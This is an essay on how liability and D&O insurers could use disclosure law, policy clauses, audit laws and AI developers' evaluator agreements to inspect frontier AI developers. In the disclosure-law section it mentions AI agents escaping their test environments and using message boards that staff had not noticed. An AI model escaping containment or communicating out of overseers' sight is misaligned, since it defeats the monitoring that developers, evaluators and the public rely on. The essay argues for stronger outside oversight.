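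Redaction can remove details that would change a premium. Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the agreement. An underwriter could use these explanations to charge more when a redaction weakens an important conclusion. The developer would then have to decide whether each removal was worth the higher premium.

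Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An insurer who had only the public report would therefore miss a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before a release, and that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The insurer would need to see the unredacted report or have its own team.

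Secure computing can keep both the developer's model and the inspector's test questions secret. A special chip runs the test in a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The developer loads the model, the inspector loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. The chip also signs a statement identifying the software it ran. Because the developer never sees the questions, it cannot train the model on them. OpenAI already offers testers a simpler protection by agreeing, in some cases, not to keep data from their sessions, but testers have to trust OpenAI to honour the agreement.

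Cryptographic proof begins with a fingerprint, a short code that the developer calculates from the weights. In practice, changing a single weight produces a different code, and nobody can work out the weights from it. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that a model with that fingerprint gave certain answers, without revealing anything else about the model. Producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model, so it is currently impractical for frontier models. As Brundage and colleagues noted, such techniques have so far been tried only on small systems outside commercial use.

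The fingerprints themselves take little computing power to produce, and insurers could use them now. A developer could send its insurer a fingerprint of its incident log every night. After a loss, the insurer could check that nobody had rewritten earlier entries. It would still need interviews and random checks to find out whether staff had left incidents out of the log.

### A trial with two versions of one report

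Transluce's pilot offers an unusually good chance to measure how redaction affects an insurer's quote. Transluce will publish one version of its findings and give the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. With OpenAI's permission, three underwriters could read the complete version under a confidentiality agreement while three others read only the public one. All six would independently quote a premium and conditions for the same hypothetical $300 million policy.

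Suppose the underwriters with the complete version asked for $25 million on average and those with the public version asked for $24 million. If underwriters within each group differed by $3 million, the redactions would have had no detectable effect on the price. It would be much more worrying if everyone with the complete version demanded an urgent repair that nobody in the other group mentioned. Six underwriters would be too few to detect a small effect, so the organisers should repeat the exercise with Apollo's two planned reports. These pilots mainly examine whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, so the results would be little guide to the effect of redactions in a report on copyright or the theft of weights.

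The same trial could test whether insurers keep secrets. The organisers could put a different harmless false detail, such as a made-up project name, in each underwriter's copy. If one of these details later turned up at a broker or a competing developer, the organisers would know whose copy had leaked. This would catch people who forward files carelessly, but not an evaluator who described a training method to a friend from memory.

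## What could oblige a developer to open its models and records

According to the terms Transluce published, it may ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. An insurer would start from a slightly stronger position, because the law already requires anyone buying business insurance to be honest about the risk.

### What an applicant must disclose

British law requires more disclosure than most American law. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business must give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins, even if the insurer asks no questions. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, meaning any that would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms. The law treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know.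 The company also ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would have revealed.

Suppose OpenAI had applied for insurance under British law in June 2026. If its senior managers knew that agents had been getting out of their test environments, they would have had to tell the insurer. The message boards that agents had been using since May are a harder case, because OpenAI's staff had not noticed them. The insurer would have to argue that a reasonable search would have found the boards among an enormous number of transcripts.

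The Act also lets an applicant meet the duty by disclosing enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more. An insurer that accepts a heavily redacted report and asks no questions may therefore find it hard to complain later about what the redactions hid.

If the applicant breaks the duty deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can treat the policy as void, refuse every claim and keep the premium. For an innocent or careless breach, the result depends on what the insurer would have done had it known. If it would have refused the business, it can treat the policy as void but must return the premium. If it would have added an exclusion, it can apply that exclusion to the claim. If it would have charged more, it can reduce its payment:

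Share of the claim paid = premium charged / premium the insurer would have charged

An insurer that charged a premium of $20 million but would have charged $25 million pays 80 per cent of a claim, or $240 million of a $300 million claim. It has to show that it would have acted differently, which is difficult if it never used incident files to set its prices.

In the United States, disclosure rules vary by state. Outside marine insurance, an applicant generally must answer the insurer's questions truthfully. It need not volunteer other facts, but it may not hide them in bad faith. Under New York's insurance law, a misstatement is material only if the insurer would have refused that contract had it known the truth.

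California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is stricter on paper. Its Insurance Code requires each party to disclose, in good faith, material facts that it knows and the other has no means of finding out. Even unintentional concealment can entitle the insurer to rescind the policy, cancelling it from the start. But the code lets either party withhold its own judgement, even when asked for it. A developer might therefore have to disclose that an agent escaped, but not how likely its researchers think another escape is. Large policies often specify which state's or country's law applies, so a developer can try to negotiate for the more lenient one.

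### Why disclosure is weaker than inspection

A duty to disclose covers what the developer knows or could reasonably find out, so an honest developer could disclose everything it knew and still leave out a fault that later caused a loss. An inspector looks for things the developer has missed.

Disclosure also happens mainly before the policy begins and at each renewal. Unless the policy requires notice of changes, the developer may be able to release a more dangerous model in between without telling the insurer. The insurer usually discovers a false or incomplete disclosure only when it investigates a claim.

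Disclosure and inspection work well together. An inspector can use the developer's disclosures to decide where to start, and the risk of losing cover gives the developer's staff a reason to search their own records before the inspector arrives.

### Writing inspection into the policy

Some insurers may already have an inspection right that they do not use. Verisk's Insurance Services Office publishes standard forms that much of the American industry adopts. Its common conditions for commercial policies let the insurer inspect at any time, and let it examine the policyholder's books and records that relate to the policy for up to three years after the policy ends. Under these conditions, the insurer has no duty to inspect and does not promise that anything is safe, which gives it some protection from lawsuits over a bad inspection.

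These clauses suit factories and payroll records better than frontier models. A developer could argue that its training logs do not relate to a general liability policy, and a large developer would probably negotiate its own wording anyway. An insurer that wants incident files, internal models and interviews with staff should list them in the contract.

An insurer could make a first inspection a condition of the policy taking effect, so a developer that refused would have no cover. For later inspections, the policy could give evaluators access within, say, ten working days of a major release or serious incident. If the developer refused, the insurer could suspend cover by written notice, as the nuclear model policy allows when an owner ignores a dangerous condition.

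British law limits this remedy. Breaking a warranty, a strict promise in the policy, suspends the insurer's liability only until the policyholder puts the breach right. The insurer also cannot reject a claim because the policyholder broke a term meant to reduce one kind of loss, if the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely. For example, a developer that blocked a check on the security of its weights could probably still claim for a copyright suit. Commercial parties can agree to stricter terms if the wording is clear.

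Suspending cover would also hurt anyone the developer injured while it was uninsured. The insurer could avoid some of this harm by varying the policy limit instead. It could offer $50 million without an inspection and $300 million with one, and return to the lower limit if the developer later refused access. The developer would lose most of its cover, but victims would still have some insurance to claim against.

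### Scarce cover and rich developers

These clauses work only if the developer wants the policy. The largest developers want cover they can't get, but this gives insurers no power until they can sell it. According to Hindustan Times, Nick Studer, head of the insurance broker Marsh Risk, says there is too little capacity for every risk of the AI boom, "but that is changing". Insurers would have the most leverage if only one or two of them could offer a large policy. Once many could, a developer could choose the least intrusive insurer.

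Brokers may encourage that. Marsh told leading insurers that if they excluded AI risks, it would advise clients to look elsewhere. It might give the same advice about an insurer that demanded incident files. However, Studer also wrote that brokers, insurers and clients would have to work together on the new risks from AI agents. Some industry officials want the American government to cover part of the liability. If the government did so without requiring inspections, developers would need private insurers even less.

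On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company needs before it sells shares to the public. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in such a filing, so the warning does not show how hard Anthropic tried to buy insurance.

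Anthropic can also afford to go without insurance. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash on hand at $131 billion. A $2 billion loss would take 1.5 per cent of that, and a $50 billion loss 38 per cent. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it cannot treat all the cash as a reserve for claims.

A developer that wanted something more formal could pay premiums to a captive, an insurer it owns, which would settle claims from its own funds. The developer would then have a policy to show customers, and no outside insurer would be entitled to inspect the developer. But the corporate group would still bear the loss, and a captive with $500 million could not pay a $2 billion claim. To cover larger claims, the captive would need to buy reinsurance, and the reinsurer could ask for the same inspection the developer had tried to avoid.

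### When refusing an inspection would cost more

Suppose one insurer offers a developer $2 billion of cover at 6 per cent if evaluators inspect the developer, and another offers the same cover at 10 per cent without an inspection. The first policy costs $120 million a year plus $5.5 million for the inspection, and the second costs $200 million, so refusing the inspection costs the developer an extra $74.5 million a year.

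That is a strong incentive, unless the developer would rather go uninsured. If the chance of a full claim is 5 per cent a year, an uninsured developer would lose an average of $100 million a year, which is $25.5 million less than the inspected policy would cost. A small company would gladly pay the difference to avoid ruin, but a company with $131 billion might not.

A developer could lose what it saves by going uninsured if its customers insisted on insurance. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. At that rate, it would earn about $7.4 billion in a year. If customers who provided just over a third of 1 per cent of its revenue left because it was uninsured, Anthropic would lose about $25.5 million in profit, enough to cancel out the saving. Hospitals, banks and governments often require suppliers to carry liability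 insurance. They could ask a frontier developer for a higher limit and for evidence that someone had inspected the developer.

A developer's fear of lawsuits could outweigh all of this. If the inspector's notes made the developer 1 percentage point more likely to lose a $10 billion case, its expected costs would rise by $100 million. An insurer that wants to see incident files therefore has to reduce that fear as well as offer a discount.

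### Directors and the share offerings

Individual directors have more reason than their company to want insurance. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when someone sues them personally over how they ran the business. Under American securities law, investors can sue directors if a registration statement contains a serious misstatement. A director can usually escape liability by showing that, after a reasonable investigation, he had good grounds to believe the statement was true. A thorough outside inspection could help him show this, though it could hurt him if he ignored the inspectors' warnings.

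CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's value could exceed $1 trillion. At a value of $1 trillion, a 10 per cent fall in the share price after a safety incident would cost shareholders $100 billion. OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public.

D&O insurers could use this to ask for safety records that a liability insurer could not get. But they would mainly want to know whether the company had misled investors, and a developer can follow a dangerous practice without misleading investors if it describes the practice accurately. Since 2022, Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has also allowed companies to cover directors through a captive, an insurer the company owns, with exclusions for misconduct such as deliberate fraud. Directors may still prefer an outside insurer, because a captive might be unable to pay if the company failed.

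### Access under European law

A government can require access without offering the developer anything in return. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. It may also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

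If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, far more than the $74.5 million in the example above.

An insurer would gain little directly. Article 78 requires the Commission and others involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, so the insurer could not get the file just by asking the AI Office. It might learn that the Commission had imposed a fine. It could also ask the developer, in the insurance application, whether the AI Office had evaluated the model and what the evaluation found.

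The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers ordinary cases, where nobody suspects a breach. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, and to give those evaluators the "appropriate" access that Charnock and colleagues tried to define. The code exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe, and developers that search for qualified evaluators but find none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories report to the AI Office and publish summaries if needed to assess or reduce the risks. Insurers can read those summaries but have no right to the reports.

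### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. An audit law gives the auditor access, but an insurer would normally need a contract with the developer to get the full report. That would still be a much smaller request than a new inspection, because the developer would already have shown its records to an outsider and paid for the work. It could object to the insurer reading the report, but no longer to the disruption or expense.

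In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on independent verification organisations, which are licensed to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. SB 813 sets up a framework for these organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to CNBC, Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day the governor signed them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would prefer Congress to require technical assessments nationally.

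The registry could save an insurer the work of vetting auditors. The insurer's policy could then require the developer to hire an auditor from the registry and share the full report. But the registry does not oblige a developer to give any auditor access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power over evaluators, and that only a law requiring evaluations and specifying their extent would change this. NPR reported around the end of September that no such law existed. The European powers come closest, but the AI Office decides when to use them.

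### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

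The companies choose the auditor and decide what it may see. The accord has had some effect, because OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors in November. But a developer could keep its pledge with an audit far shallower than an underwriter would want, and the pledge does not entitle an insurer to the findings.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, suggested that insurance could strengthen the accord. If staff report a safety problem internally under the accord, he said, a directors and officers (D&O) insurer might in some circumstances use that report to deny cover. The threat of losing cover would work best on directors who would otherwise ignore a warning. It could also discourage staff from writing warnings down, which would leave both the engineers and the insurer worse informed. An insurer could avoid this by penalising directors only for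 failing to act on a report within a fixed time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have signed since October

Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers improved quickly in the autumn of 2026. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The three METR staff who wrote it had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that another METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access".

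UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. In the lowest, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, where Anthropic encourages its staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. OpenAI's agreements of November are more restrictive:

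| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Possible redactions | Narrow categories, including customer data, privileged information and some details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

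OpenAI also gave METR a narrower task than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. However, it and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

The value of Anthropic's new terms depends on how Anthropic interprets them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, was a separate project that gave Anthropic wider rights to redact. METR examined internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic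 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drove the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a weaker one to keep it from an underwriter bound by a confidentiality agreement. The finding matters for insurance because the faster the models improve, the less an insurer can infer about the coming year from last year's inspection. Under the new terms, Anthropic could remove such evidence again only if it fell into a narrow permitted category, such as some details of model architecture. A broad reading of "architecture" would undo much of the improvement over the old terms.

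None of the three tiers is designed for insurers, and an insurer's evaluators might not qualify for any of them. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. An insurer would depend on Anthropic for premiums and might own some of its shares through investments once they were on sale. Anthropic has not always applied its standards strictly, since its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, also runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

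An insurer would do better to ask for METR's findings than to ask to work on site at the developer. It would need permission to use the findings in setting a price, but not the right to publish them, which METR negotiated. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before the assessors publish. A developer could let its insurer read the findings as they stood before the fixes.

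So far, developers have given outsiders access after public incidents, resignations and political pressure, and insurers have had no visible part in those decisions. Insurers could show that they have leverage at the first renewal after a frontier developer goes public. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that Anthropic planned to go public in late November 2026, so an annual renewal would fall in late 2027. Suppose Anthropic's main liability insurer then offered a much higher limit on condition that the insurer's evaluators could read METR's unredacted findings and the incident files. Insurers would have real bargaining power if Anthropic agreed, or if it refused and had to accept far less cover. If it refused and bought the same limit elsewhere at a similar price, or moved the risk to a captive insurer without losing customers, they would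 have very little.
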